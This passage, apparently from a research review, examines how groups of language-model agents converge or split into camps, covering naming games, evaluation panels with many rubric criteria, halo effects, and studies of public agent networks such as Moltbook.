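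Larger groups were more predictable. With one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on the favoured word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

The effects may be weaker in an evaluation panel, because these agents earned points for matching and panel members normally do not. Each group also contained only one model. City St George's, Flint's university, named groups that mix models as one of the next steps for research.

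### Which model prevails in a mixed group

Okawa ran a small test of mixed groups, with one agent each from GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek. As Okawa varied a built-in bias, the final average ranged from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed groups and from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups of three copies of one model. Okawa could predict the mixed results from the single-model groups by averaging a separate tanh curve for each model.

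Mixing weakens the consensus partly because leanings in different directions cancel out, but a consensus may still form. If half of a large group has βh = 0.1 and the other half has βh = −0.1, the group as a whole has no leaning. With βJ = 1.5, it will still move to one side, but which side is random.

When models differ in capability, the outcome is less random. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a naming game with groups of 24 agents, eight from each of three models in the same family. The labels were meaningless strings of letters, and agents got no reward for agreeing. Each agent's memory started with 20 copies of its own model's label. One agent then gave a label to another, which added it to its memory and dropped the oldest entry.

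In all seven families, groups most often settled on the label of the strongest model. In groups of two models, the larger model's label prevailed 67% of the time with GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% with Claude and 83% with Qwen 3.5. With three models of similar size from different families, each model's label prevailed 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, which is fairly close to chance.

To describe this, Minegishi and colleagues gave each model an assertion strength w, which measures how strongly it favours the most common label in its memory. If xₖ is the share of label k in the group's answers, it changes at the rate

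dxₖ/dτ = xₖ(wₖxₖ − Σₗ wₗxₗ²)

where one unit of τ is the time it takes to replace an agent's whole memory, or 20 rounds. The strengths of the three Gemma 4 models were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If each label starts with a third of the answers, the largest model's label initially grows at a rate of about 13% per unit of time and the middle one's at 5%, while the smallest one's shrinks at 18%.

The researchers estimated these strengths from the same games, so the equation describes the advantage more than explains it. They suggest that larger models follow patterns in their prompts better and therefore repeat their own label more consistently.

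Discussion could cancel the benefit of adding weaker models to a panel. The small open models that Hossain and colleagues tested made the mixed panel more independent, but the judges never talked to each other. If they had, the small models might have shifted toward the stronger models' views. A panel that needs independent judgements should therefore keep the scores its members gave before the discussion.

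### How a shared start affects a long list of criteria

None of these studies gave a group many criteria to discuss, so we can only infer how shared training affects a long agenda. Suppose each agent's opinions are a list of weights, as in the learning-agent model, and a part shared by all agents accounts for 80% of each list's squared length. If the rest is random and unrelated, two agents have an overlap (ρ) of 0.8. By the model's formula, arccos(ρ)/π, they disagree on about 20% of random issues, compared with 50% for agents with unrelated views. On twenty criteria, that means about four disagreements instead of ten.

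An overlap of 0.8 is plausible for language models. Yes-or-no answers from two agents with that overlap would have a correlation of 0.59, close to the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among the errors of their three frontier judges from different developers. The comparison is rough because errors are not opinions.

If a long agenda kept such a group near its starting state, its members would still agree on about 80% of issues at the end. An observer who saw only the final scores could easily conclude that the discussion had produced this agreement.

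Agreement could even fall during the discussion without anyone noticing. The formula that Kinzel and colleagues derived for agents who learn only from disagreement can be used to estimate this. When agents may start with shared views, its J₀ is the length of the average of their starting lists of weights, multiplied by the square root of the number of agents. For ten agents whose lists start with length 1, J₀ is 1 if their views are unrelated and about 2.9 if they share 80% of their views.

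At a learning rate of 1, the ten agents with unrelated views would end up disagreeing on about 45% of new issues. Disagreement among the ten with a shared start would rise from 20% to about 25%, so they would look much more united than the first group even though the discussion had pushed them slightly apart.

To avoid this mistake, an experimenter would need to measure the overlap between agents before the first message. It would also help to have a second group score the same criteria repeatedly without discussion, as Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues did with a single topic.

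### When different developers bring ready-made camps

Shared leanings can also divide a group if some agents have one set and the rest have another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared how far models' answers deviated from the expected ones on 62 questions. Eight models deviated in very similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.90. Claude and Gemini had correlations below 0.20 with that cluster and only 0.12 with each other. Hossain and colleagues found a similar gap between frontier judges and small open ones, whose errors had an average correlation of just 0.07.

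These low correlations mean the blocs are unrelated rather than opposed. If a panel had two such blocs, with an overlap of 0.8 inside each and 0 between them, agents in the same bloc would disagree on about four of twenty criteria, and agents in different blocs on about ten. Fully opposed blocs would disagree on all twenty.

Even so, the two blocs would already disagree before the discussion began, and this could be mistaken for polarisation caused by the discussion. On each of the ten or so contested criteria, most of one bloc would take one side and most of the other bloc the opposite side, so an agent's view on one of these criteria would predict its views on the rest.

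Whether discussion removes the division may depend on how strong the leanings are. Suppose half of a large group has βh = 1 on some criterion, the other half has βh = −1, and βJ is again 1.5. Averaging the two tanh curves, as Okawa does for mixed groups, gives a stable even split, with 88% of each half on its own side. Every agent is inclined to follow a majority, but the opposing leanings keep one from forming. The groups in Minegishi and colleagues' naming game also started in separate camps, but the labels were meaningless, so the agents had no real leanings to keep them apart.

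Distrust could turn unrelated blocs into opposed ones. In the trust model of Caticha and colleagues, small chance differences at the start determined which camp each agent joined. In a panel of agents from different developers, an agent's developer might determine its camp instead, because agents from the same bloc would agree more often and so come to trust one another.

Language models may also favour similar models without knowing who they are. When Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct, the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). If agents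 in a debate also find arguments from similar models more convincing, they will be persuaded mostly by their own bloc. Swapping the developers' names on the messages would test this. If agents still yielded more often to models like themselves, the content of the arguments would be the likely cause, and hiding the names would not prevent blocs from forming.

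## What happens when agents judge many criteria at once

Opinion models treat every criterion as a separate issue, but this may not hold for a panel of language models. Some panels never discuss their criteria as one agenda. In others, the scores on different criteria mostly reflect a single overall impression. A rubric (a written list of criteria) with twenty entries can therefore amount to far fewer separate issues.

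### Whether panels discuss their criteria together

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early panel of this kind. By default, two copies of the same GPT model took on different personas and discussed the text they were judging for two turns, without being asked to agree. The system then took a majority vote or averaged their scores.

Chan and colleagues compared the results with human ratings of 360 chatbot replies on four criteria. The GPT-4 panel matched the human ratings better than a single GPT-4 judge did on naturalness, coherence and engagingness, but worse on groundedness (whether a reply uses the facts it was given). The ChatGPT panel matched them better than a single ChatGPT judge did on engagingness and groundedness, but worse on naturalness and coherence. Some of these differences may be due to chance. The average over the four criteria hides them all, because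 each panel's average correlation with human ratings was less than 0.03 higher than the single judge's.

When the same system compared answers to open-ended questions, the agents weighed detail, brevity and relevance in one conversation. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) uses a similar prompt that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, but each agent gives only one overall score from 1 to 10. That score doesn't show what the agent thought of each quality.

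Other systems run a separate debate on each criterion. In *M-MAD* (2024), which evaluates translations, a pair of agents debates each dimension of quality, a checker looks for agreement after every round, and a final judge merges the results. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), an advocate and a sceptic argue about one trait of an essay, and a third agent scores that trait. If each debate starts fresh, factions spanning all the criteria cannot form, because no agent carries its opinions or distrust from one criterion to the next.

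Many recent rubric systems have no discussion. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026), one judge reads all the criteria in a single call and marks each as met or not met. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time in its main runs. This is because of the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of something affects the scores for its separate qualities.

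The panel of ten agents from the first section differs from all of these designs because every agent reads all the others' scores on all twenty criteria. This arrangement is the most likely to produce factions across the agenda, and it could also easily let a general impression spread from one criterion to another.

### How many separate criteria a rubric amounts to

If scores on different criteria rise and fall together, twenty criteria contain fewer than twenty separate opinions. The effective number of criteria measures how many they are worth. For D criteria with the same correlation r between every pair, it is

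D_eff = D / (1 + (D − 1)r²)

The formula is a special case of the participation ratio, which *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) applies to judges. D correlated scores can be rewritten as D uncorrelated combinations of those scores, each accounting for some amount λ of the variation. The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², equals D if all the combinations account for the same amount, and 1 if a single combination accounts for all the variation.

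If twenty criteria are correlated at 0.5, one combination (in effect, the overall impression) has a λ of 10.5, and the other nineteen each have a λ of 0.5. The ratio is then 20²/(10.5² + 19 × 0.5²), or about 3.5. If the correlation is 0.7, the ratio falls to about 1.9.

| Correlation between criteria | 5 criteria | 20 criteria | 100 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 10.1 |
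| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Adding more criteria of the same kind soon makes almost no difference, because the effective number of criteria cannot exceed 1/r², where r is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.5, a rubric of a thousand criteria has an effective number below four.

The previous section's formula for judges looks similar but does not square the correlation. It measures how much averaging reduces error. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies it to nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.39, and finds that they are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The version that squares the correlation measures how many separate directions scores can vary in, which is what matters for the length of an agenda.

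The effective number does not come from an opinion model, so a rubric worth 3.5 criteria need not behave exactly like three or four unrelated issues. But the learning-agent model gives a reason to expect something similar. Suppose twenty issues have an overlap of 0.5 with one another, and an agent starts mildly in favour of all of them, with a conviction of 0.4. It then hears 50 agreements on each issue, 1,000 in total, with η = 1 and δ = 0.01 as before. Each agreement adds a full step of 0.01 on the issue under discussion and half a step on the other nineteen, so the agent's conviction on every issue rises to

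0.4 + 50 × 0.01 × (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 5.65

It now takes six disagreements in a row to change the agent's mind on an issue. If the twenty issues were unrelated, its conviction would be only 0.9, and a single disagreement would be enough. With one issue and the same 1,000 agreements, it would take eleven. A long agenda of related issues therefore falls between these two cases, and the agent's opinions tend to harden together. The paper that proposed the learning-agent model similarly grouped the case of many highly correlated subjects with the case of a few subjects.

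### Why criteria overlap

Some of the overlap between criteria is already in their wording. *ARCO* (2026) gives three examples of rubrics with seven criteria each. One repeats the same criterion seven times, another expresses a single theme in seven ways, and the last covers five themes. *CDRRM* (2026) randomly deleted a few criteria from the rubrics used to train a reward model (a model that scores answers). The model's accuracy stayed between 95.2% and 95.7%, so the deleted criteria had added little.

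Designers disagree about whether to remove such overlap. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) prunes redundant criteria and adjusts the weights of correlated ones so that the total does not count the same quality several times. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), in which models in several roles write criteria for one rubric, removes only exact duplicates, on the grounds that a quality several roles mention independently is probably important. That may justify giving the quality more weight in a total, but the repeated criteria still do not give a panel more subjects to disagree about.

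A designer could check whether criteria overlap before any agent scores a draft. In their trust model, Caticha and colleagues represent an issue by the list of numbers that a language model computes internally when it reads a question about it. Comparing such lists for every pair of criteria would give a first estimate of how related they are, but only a rough one, since two criteria can use similar words and still divide a panel differently.

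### Whether judges' scores move together

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested language models as judges of text in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*. They altered texts in 18 ways, each aimed at particular qualities, and concluded that the models confuse criteria with one another.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a later study, analysed how scores vary together in 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o on five criteria. Correctness, completeness and style mostly followed one common factor, while safety and conciseness hardly followed it. The published figures imply correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 among the first three criteria and much weaker ones between the other pairs, which makes the five criteria equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones.

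*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found an even stronger overlap among the same five criteria. With four judges, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. If it were 0.93 for every pair, the five criteria would be equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. All four judges are now old models.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports a larger test with newer models, in which twelve models scored 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on five competencies. The average correlation between competencies ranged from 0.48 for one judge, which makes the five equivalent to 2.6 independent competencies, to 0.79 for another, which makes them equivalent to 1.4. The human scores for the same essays had a correlation of 0.64, which makes them equivalent to 1.9.

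Human ratings also overlap across criteria. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reduced 30 measures that people had used to rate language models to four factors. But scores don't always reduce to a single overall impression. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), people and language models reviewed feedback written for students, and the analysis supported five factors, although the patterns of correlation differed between people and models.

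### Which correlations matter for factions

Most of these figures are correlations across texts. Essays that score high on one competency tend to score high on another, which could simply mean that good writers are good at several things. Sunkavalli makes the same point and does not treat the raw correlations as evidence of a halo effect.

Factions depend on correlations across agents, such as whether an agent that gives a draft a higher mark for clarity than its colleagues do also gives it a higher mark for originality. Correlations across drafts can be high even when all ten agents agree on every mark, because a draft that is good on one criterion may be good on the others.

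Sunkavalli's measure of halo is closer to what is needed. It removes the effects of the essay's quality and the judge's usual harshness, then checks whether a judge that is unexpectedly generous about one competency in an essay is also generous about the others. The average correlation was 0.26, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49. Twenty criteria with a correlation of 0.26 would be equivalent to about 8.6 independent ones, many more than the raw correlations suggest.

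Scoring each competency in a separate call reduced the halo. For the six cheaper models that Sunkavalli tested, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. On a rubric with twenty criteria, that would raise the effective number of criteria from about 7 to about 13. These conversions are rough because the correlation is very sensitive to the method used to measure it. The same human raters had correlations between 0.00 and 0.26 in one analysis and between 0.36 and 0.59 in another. When Sunkavalli analysed models and people together on the same essays, one of the two human raters showed at least as much halo as every model.

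Feuer and colleagues also tried scoring criteria one at a time. The scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the evaluated models stayed the same. This does not contradict Sunkavalli's result, since a ranking can stay the same even if the criteria become less correlated.

The judges in these studies did not talk to one another. Separate calls might protect less against halo once discussion begins, because an agent that reads another agent's critiques on all twenty criteria can form an overall impression from them. Researchers would need to measure halo before and after a debate to find out.

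### When harsh and lenient judges look like factions

A panel that mixes models can seem to have a harsh camp and a lenient one before the debate starts. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, Sunkavalli's most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the essays an average of 30 points above the human reference, while the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them an average of 189 points below. Yet both judges' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores, at 0.50 and 0.53.

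The gap of 219 points comes to about 44 points per competency, slightly more than one 40-point step on the scale. According to Sunkavalli's breakdown of the scores, differences in harshness account for about 42% of the variation among judges on the same essay. An agent that is harsh about everything will disagree with a lenient one on many criteria at once, so the two would look like opponents on a simple measure of overlap.

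An experimenter can distinguish harshness from a real difference of opinion by taking each model's score for a draft and subtracting the score it usually gives other drafts on that criterion. When Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to correct the judges this way, their typical error fell from 191 points to 160, so much of the disagreement remained.

Researchers also have to repeat the correction whenever a model changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. If researchers upgraded one of a panel's models halfway through a study, that agent could appear to have joined the harsh camp even if the debate had not influenced it.

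### Experiments with several topics

*MTOS* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of agenda length. Fifty agents running on Qwen2.5-7B held opinions on a scale from −2 to +2 and interacted for 30 rounds. Some groups discussed one topic and others discussed several unrelated ones. Zuo and colleagues conclude that unrelated topics spread the agents' attention and slow the growth of like-minded clusters.

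The fall in the variance of opinion, where a larger fall means more convergence, does not clearly support this.

| Condition | Change in variance |
|---|---|
| One topic | −1.57 |
| Several topics, full system | −1.19 |
| Several topics, without fading opinions | −1.49 |
| Several topics, without topic recommendations | −1.99 |
| Several topics, without any of the special mechanisms | −2.16 |

The full multi-topic system includes mechanisms that gradually weaken opinions, choose whom each agent talks to, and recommend topics based on their popularity and each agent's fatigue. Without these mechanisms, the groups with several topics converged more than the group with one. The mechanisms, rather than the number of topics alone, therefore seem to explain why the full system preserved more disagreement. However, the groups with several topics could also have converged more because their opinions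 were more spread out at the start.

The comparison has other problems. The single-topic groups ran in a different simulation system, and the paper does not state how many topics the other groups discussed. Each pair of agents also discussed only one topic per meeting, so more topics meant less discussion of each, as in the learning-agent model. The study therefore cannot show whether adding topics has any effect of its own.

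Zuo and colleagues also varied how a new topic related to the main one. Opinions converged quickly when the topics were strongly related and the same position made sense on both, but stayed diverse when the topics were strongly opposed. The relation between topics also affects outcomes in several of the mathematical models.

Other experiments include several topics but keep their number fixed. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) recreates Axelrod's model with 100 language-model agents on a grid, each with five cultural features and five options per feature. Over 100 rounds, the share of agents in clusters of four or more grew from 0% to 38%, so neighbours became more alike, but the whole grid did not become uniform. A longer run would be needed to show whether the boundaries between clusters last or the grid is slowly moving towards a single culture. Researchers could test the agenda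 effect by repeating the simulation with two, five and ten features.

*Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) gave agents the positions of political coalitions and compared their opinions on each topic with the predictions of the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. The overall trends were similar, but the agents sometimes moved abruptly where the rule predicted gradual change. On nuclear energy, for instance, two coalitions shifted sharply towards neutral. These results show how groups behave on different topics, but not whether having more topics changes the outcome. Brockers and colleagues used twelve topics, but their results don't show this either, because each pair of agents discussed only one topic.

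None of these experiments varies the number of topics while holding the amount of discussion per topic fixed. A suitable test would give the same panel five, ten or twenty criteria, with the same number of scores and critiques on each, and measure the overlap between every pair of agents before and after discussion. The results should include the effective number of criteria, because twenty criteria correlated at 0.5 are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones and so could be effectively fewer than five unrelated criteria.

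Even then, criteria that get equal discussion might not get equal attention. In ChatEval, more turns did not clearly improve the panel's verdicts, and Chan and colleagues suspect the growing length of the conversation was the reason. Critiques on twenty criteria are four times as long as critiques on five, and if agents skimmed them, the dilution would return.

### How a total score can hide camps

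Rubric systems often combine the verdicts on all criteria into one number. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, this number is

r = Σₖ wₖhₖ / Σₖ wₖ

where hₖ is 1 if the text meets criterion k and 0 if it does not, and wₖ is the weight of the criterion. A panel that uses scores from 0 to 10 can take a weighted average in the same way. The table shows four invented agents who weight all criteria equally.

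| Agent | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Originality | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 5 |

A and B disagree with C and D on every criterion, yet all four agents give the draft the same average, because each agent's high marks on two criteria offset its low marks on the other two. In the first section's panel with two camps, two agents gave only 9s and the others only 1s, so each agent's average would have shown the division. If accuracy counted double here, the averages would be 5.8 and 4.2, a gap of only 1.6 points between agents that are eight points apart on every criterion.

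*Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) reaches a related conclusion about people who learn from the same public information. Their beliefs can move apart on every issue, but whether their overall positions also move apart depends on whether each issue contributes separately to those positions.

Averages can also affect which agents talk to each other. In one version of MTOS, agents talk only to neighbours whose average opinion over all topics is close to their own. An agent with opinions of +2 and −2 on two topics has the same average as one with −2 and +2, so the system would put them in contact even though they hold opposite views on both topics. A group that chose contacts by comparing each topic separately might stay more divided.

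A final judge can similarly hide a division. In an example from ChatEval, three agents compared two answers about coping with stress. One leaned towards the more detailed answer throughout, while another thought both were equally valuable. The final verdict was a tie, as it would have been if all three had found no difference. In M-MAD, the final judge removes redundant points and calculates a score from the number of major and minor errors. That score does not show whether the debaters agreed at once or only after several rounds.

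A judge's overall verdict sometimes does not follow from its own scores on the criteria. Feuer and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each judge's verdicts its criterion scores could explain. The scores left about 26% unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. But when they converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which rank competitors by wins and losses as in chess, the criterion scores explained 99.8% of the variation. An orderly final ranking is therefore poor evidence that a panel's members agree, or even that each applied the rubric consistently.

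To detect camps like those in the table above, a panel needs to keep every agent's score on every criterion. The overlap calculated from these scores is 1 for A and B, and −1 for A and C.

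## What is seen in public networks of AI agents

Public networks contain far more agents and topics than any laboratory panel, but nobody asks their agents to score a fixed list of criteria. Researchers therefore have to infer the agents' opinions, and what changed them, from posts, replies and votes.

Most of the evidence comes from Moltbook, a site like Reddit where AI agents, rather than people, post, comment and vote in topical forums. It opened in late January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents. It finds many of the activity patterns known from human sites but does not measure opinions.

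### Measuring similarity instead of opinion

Studies that follow Moltbook over time mostly compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, and their distance is 1 minus the similarity.

Overlap in the learning-agent model is also a cosine, but it measures something different from the similarity between embeddings. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) points out that embeddings respond to topic, genre, length and a model's typical phrasing. Posts for and against a carbon tax share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so their embeddings may be close together. An agent could therefore reverse its opinion with little change in its embeddings, and two factions arguing about the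 same subject could appear to agree.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) and *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) also used similar measures.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Agents | Texts | Did agents' texts grow more alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Li and Zhou | Launch to 8 February | 38,830 who posted | 290,251 posts, 1.8 million comments | No |
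| Li, Han and colleagues | 27 January to 6 May | 179,062, of whom 46,258 posted in the forums analysed | 3.1 million posts, 1.7 million comments | In some forums, but not across the platform |
| Lai and colleagues | 27 January to 15 June | 181,585, of whom 30,076 were in the main analysis | 13.5 million posts and comments | Slightly |

### Whether agents grow more alike

Li, Li and Zhou averaged the embeddings of all posts from each day. After the first few days, these averages were almost identical from one day to the next, while individual posts stayed as varied as before. Individual agents also changed little between the first and second halves of their posting histories, and they were as likely to move away from the platform's average as towards it.

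Li, Han and colleagues studied 42 forums over a longer period. Posts grew significantly more alike in 12 of them and significantly less alike in 8. Across the forums as a whole, posts became more varied, and the forums' vocabularies became less similar to one another.

Agents who stayed did not adapt to their own communities. Those active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks showed no significant convergence in any of the forums that had converged overall. Newcomers' first posts already resembled the forum they chose (an average similarity of 0.47) more than a randomly chosen other forum (0.34). Agents whose posts fitted in also stayed slightly longer, an average of 3.7 weeks compared with 3.4.

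Sorting can look like persuasion. For example, suppose six of ten agents in a forum favour a proposal and four oppose it, so 47% of pairs agree. If three opponents leave and three supporters join, 80% of pairs agree, although no agent has changed its mind.

Lai and colleagues followed individual agents as they aged. Over the first four weeks, the distance between an agent's own texts fell by 0.013 per week, so agents became more repetitive. The distance to the most similar texts by other agents fell by only 0.0024 per week, and this decline was no longer clearly different from zero when the researchers compared agents of different ages in the same week to rule out platform-wide changes. Among agents observed for at least four weeks, only 45% moved closer to others.

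These results can be compatible with the growing variety that Li, Han and colleagues found, because they compared random pairs of posts, whereas Lai and colleagues compared each text with its five nearest neighbours. If posts within each forum become more alike while the forums become more different from each other, near neighbours get closer and random pairs get further apart.

Any convergence was small compared with how similar the agents already were. The average distance to the nearest texts by others was 0.32 for agents and 0.50 for Reddit users. Convergence at 0.0024 per week would take about 75 weeks to produce that gap, but the gap was already there in the agents' first weeks. Much of it is probably due to shared training.

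### Whether agents respond to one another

Li, Li and Zhou also tested influence directly and found what they call "interaction without influence". They compared about 20 posts that an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with about 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no closer to that post than the earlier ones had been. Votes had no visible effect either, since agents' next posts did not move towards their most popular earlier ones.

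The test could easily miss short-lived influence. If a discussion changed only an agent's next post, averaging over twenty posts would shrink the effect to a twentieth of its size. In a survey by Lai and colleagues, 34 of 50 agent owners said that other agents' reactions had influenced their agent quite a bit or a great deal, although an owner's impression is weaker evidence than a comparison of posts.

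Passing topics can also make agents appear to influence each other. Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, repeatedly sampled up to 750 recent Moltbook posts in April and May. Samples taken several hours apart were much less similar in average content than those taken close together. Two agents that post in the same hour may therefore resemble each other because they are writing about the same news. Li, Li and Zhou allowed for this by repeating their test with random posts from the same day, and got nearly the same result. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) warns that a reply shows an association between two agents, but not that one influenced the other.

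A small public wiki provides better evidence of influence, because its records show what each agent could have read before writing. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed 5,929 edits made under 1,201 usernames, nearly all from 16 to 22 June. The agents typically worked for an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards, but their notes stayed on the pages.

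The researchers followed 17 choices between two ways of writing the same thing, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of a task. The probability that an agent used form A was roughly

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

where ρ is the share of form A among the uses already on the page. The constant μ_A is the chance of writing A when the page contains only B, and μ_B is the reverse. Together they averaged 0.09 for names that agents had coined on the wiki and 0.28 for typographic habits such as capital letters. When the page and recent edits elsewhere on the wiki favoured different forms, agents followed the page 72% of the time.

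Agents on the same page often had the same task, which might explain some of their shared wording. But two agents are unlikely to coin the same name independently, so copying is the most plausible explanation for shared coined names.

Copying also preserves early chance differences. Suppose the first three uses on a page are all form A, and μ_A and μ_B are equal. According to the formula, A's average share after 30 uses would still be about 91% for a coined name and 77% for a typographic habit. If agents ignored the page and chose at random, it would be 55%. A page changes slowly because each new note is a smaller part of what the next agent reads. Hegselmann and Krause give a similar example, in which an agent gives less and less weight to another's opinion.

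As a result, each page was fairly consistent but pages differed from one another, even though their writers kept changing. However, this is influence over wording, and agents can copy a label without adopting an opinion. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia also analysed each choice separately, so their results do not show whether pages that differed on one convention also differed on the others.

### How the same patterns can arise without influence

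An agent can look stubborn because of its owner's instructions. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), Moltbook owners write files that specify their agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent told to promote a particular investment will keep returning to it whatever others reply. In an opinion model, this would look like a strong attachment to the agent's starting opinion.

Owners can also cause sudden changes by editing their agents' instructions, and these edits may look like changes of mind. Of the 53 owners Lai and colleagues surveyed, 94% had changed their agent's set-up, and about two-thirds did so at least weekly. These owners had relatively distinctive agents, so others may intervene less. If one owner gives many agents the same instructions, those agents will also look like a bloc before they have read anything. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites an early estimate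 that about 17,000 people's accounts controlled 1.5 million registered agents.

Some of the text may come from people, who could post under an agent's name. Ning Li tried to detect human involvement from the timing of posts, because the software behind most agents activates them at regular intervals. The data covered 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Among the 9,838 that had posted at least five times, 15.3% posted regularly enough to suggest autonomy, and 54.8% posted irregularly enough to suggest human prompting.

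Irregular timing is uncertain evidence of human prompting, since technical problems can also cause it, and irregular agents were no more likely than regular ones to use promotional language or show other suspected signs of prompting. A 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents, offers some support for the method. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 88% had irregular rhythms. If people wrote or prompted many of the posts, an exchange between two agents could partly be an exchange between their owners.

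A few very active accounts can also distort platform-wide averages. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, until the platform intervened and their share of activity fell to 0.5%. If their comments were repetitive, removing them would have made the discussion look more varied, even if no other agent behaved differently.

Shared models also create similarity because when a developer updates a model, all the agents that use it may start to write differently at once. Li, Han and colleagues checked for platform-wide shifts by subtracting each week's average embedding. Posts still tended to grow more alike in 32 of the 42 forums, so a uniform shift cannot explain the whole pattern. But an update to one model could affect some forums more than others if the agents that use it are concentrated there. Moltbook's agents run on many models that change over time, and Lai and colleagues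 acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the model's effects from the owner's.

Short memory can hide influence that occurred. Li, Han and colleagues describe Moltbook agents as having no lasting autobiographical memory, while *When Agents Talk* lists a file that carries information between sessions. What an agent saves probably varies. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) concludes that posts depend largely on the text the model has in its context when it writes, including its identity file and instructions. An agent might concede a point in one thread, fail to save the concession and argue its original position the next day. Someone who compared only its daily posts would conclude that other agents had never influenced it.

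### Whether opposing factions form

Moltbook shows few signs of camps that argue with each other. Ning Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When an autonomous agent received a comment, it almost never commented on the other agent's posts in return, so the same agents must rarely have argued at length. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) found that Moltbook discussions were less toxic than human ones and often turned to the nature of AI.

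However, language models can disagree politely and praise posts they would not endorse, so politeness does not prove agreement. *Agents in the Wild*, which covers 27,269 agents over nine days, reports that "tribal identities" and organised religion appeared within three to five days, although it calls the interaction structurally hollow. A group with its own name and beliefs counts as a faction in this report only if its members also oppose another group across many issues, and none of these studies measures that.

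The closest evidence on political factions comes from Chirper.ai, a network similar to X. Owners write a short description of each agent, and the platform then runs the agent on one of several models without the owner's direct control (*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, 2026). *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) scored each agent's ideology by averaging over its political posts. The follower network was much more polarised than two comparison networks, one human and one generated by a language model. But agents were less inclined to follow others with similar politics than members of either comparison network were.

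The way agents were selected may account for some of this polarisation. The analysis included only agents with at least five political posts and an average score of at least 0.25 in either direction, so it left out moderates. It would also tend to leave out agents that were firmly left-wing on gun control and equally firmly right-wing on taxes, because their average scores would be near zero. Researchers would need to count such agents to find out whether opinions align across topics.

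Differences between forums on Moltbook are weak evidence of factions, because agents in a cybersecurity forum and a philosophy forum can develop very different vocabularies without disagreeing about anything. Similarity within a forum is also weak evidence that discussion produced consensus, because agents that were already alike may have gathered there.

Li, Li and Zhou found that individual agents on Moltbook seemed to change little. This stability looks more like trapped dynamics than like the learning-agent model with 1,000 issues, where the overall pattern of disagreement stays the same but the agents probably keep changing their minds. However, fixed instructions could explain the stability on Moltbook even if the agents had no influence on each other.

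To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to ask the same agents the same questions on several issues repeatedly over time, and to know the agents' models, their instructions and what they had read. Public posts are a poor way to ask, because agents often don't reply. Li, Li and Zhou published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts, and only 15 received any comments. Asking through owners may work better. Lai and colleagues asked the 11 owners they interviewed to pass four questions to their agents, and six returned the answers.
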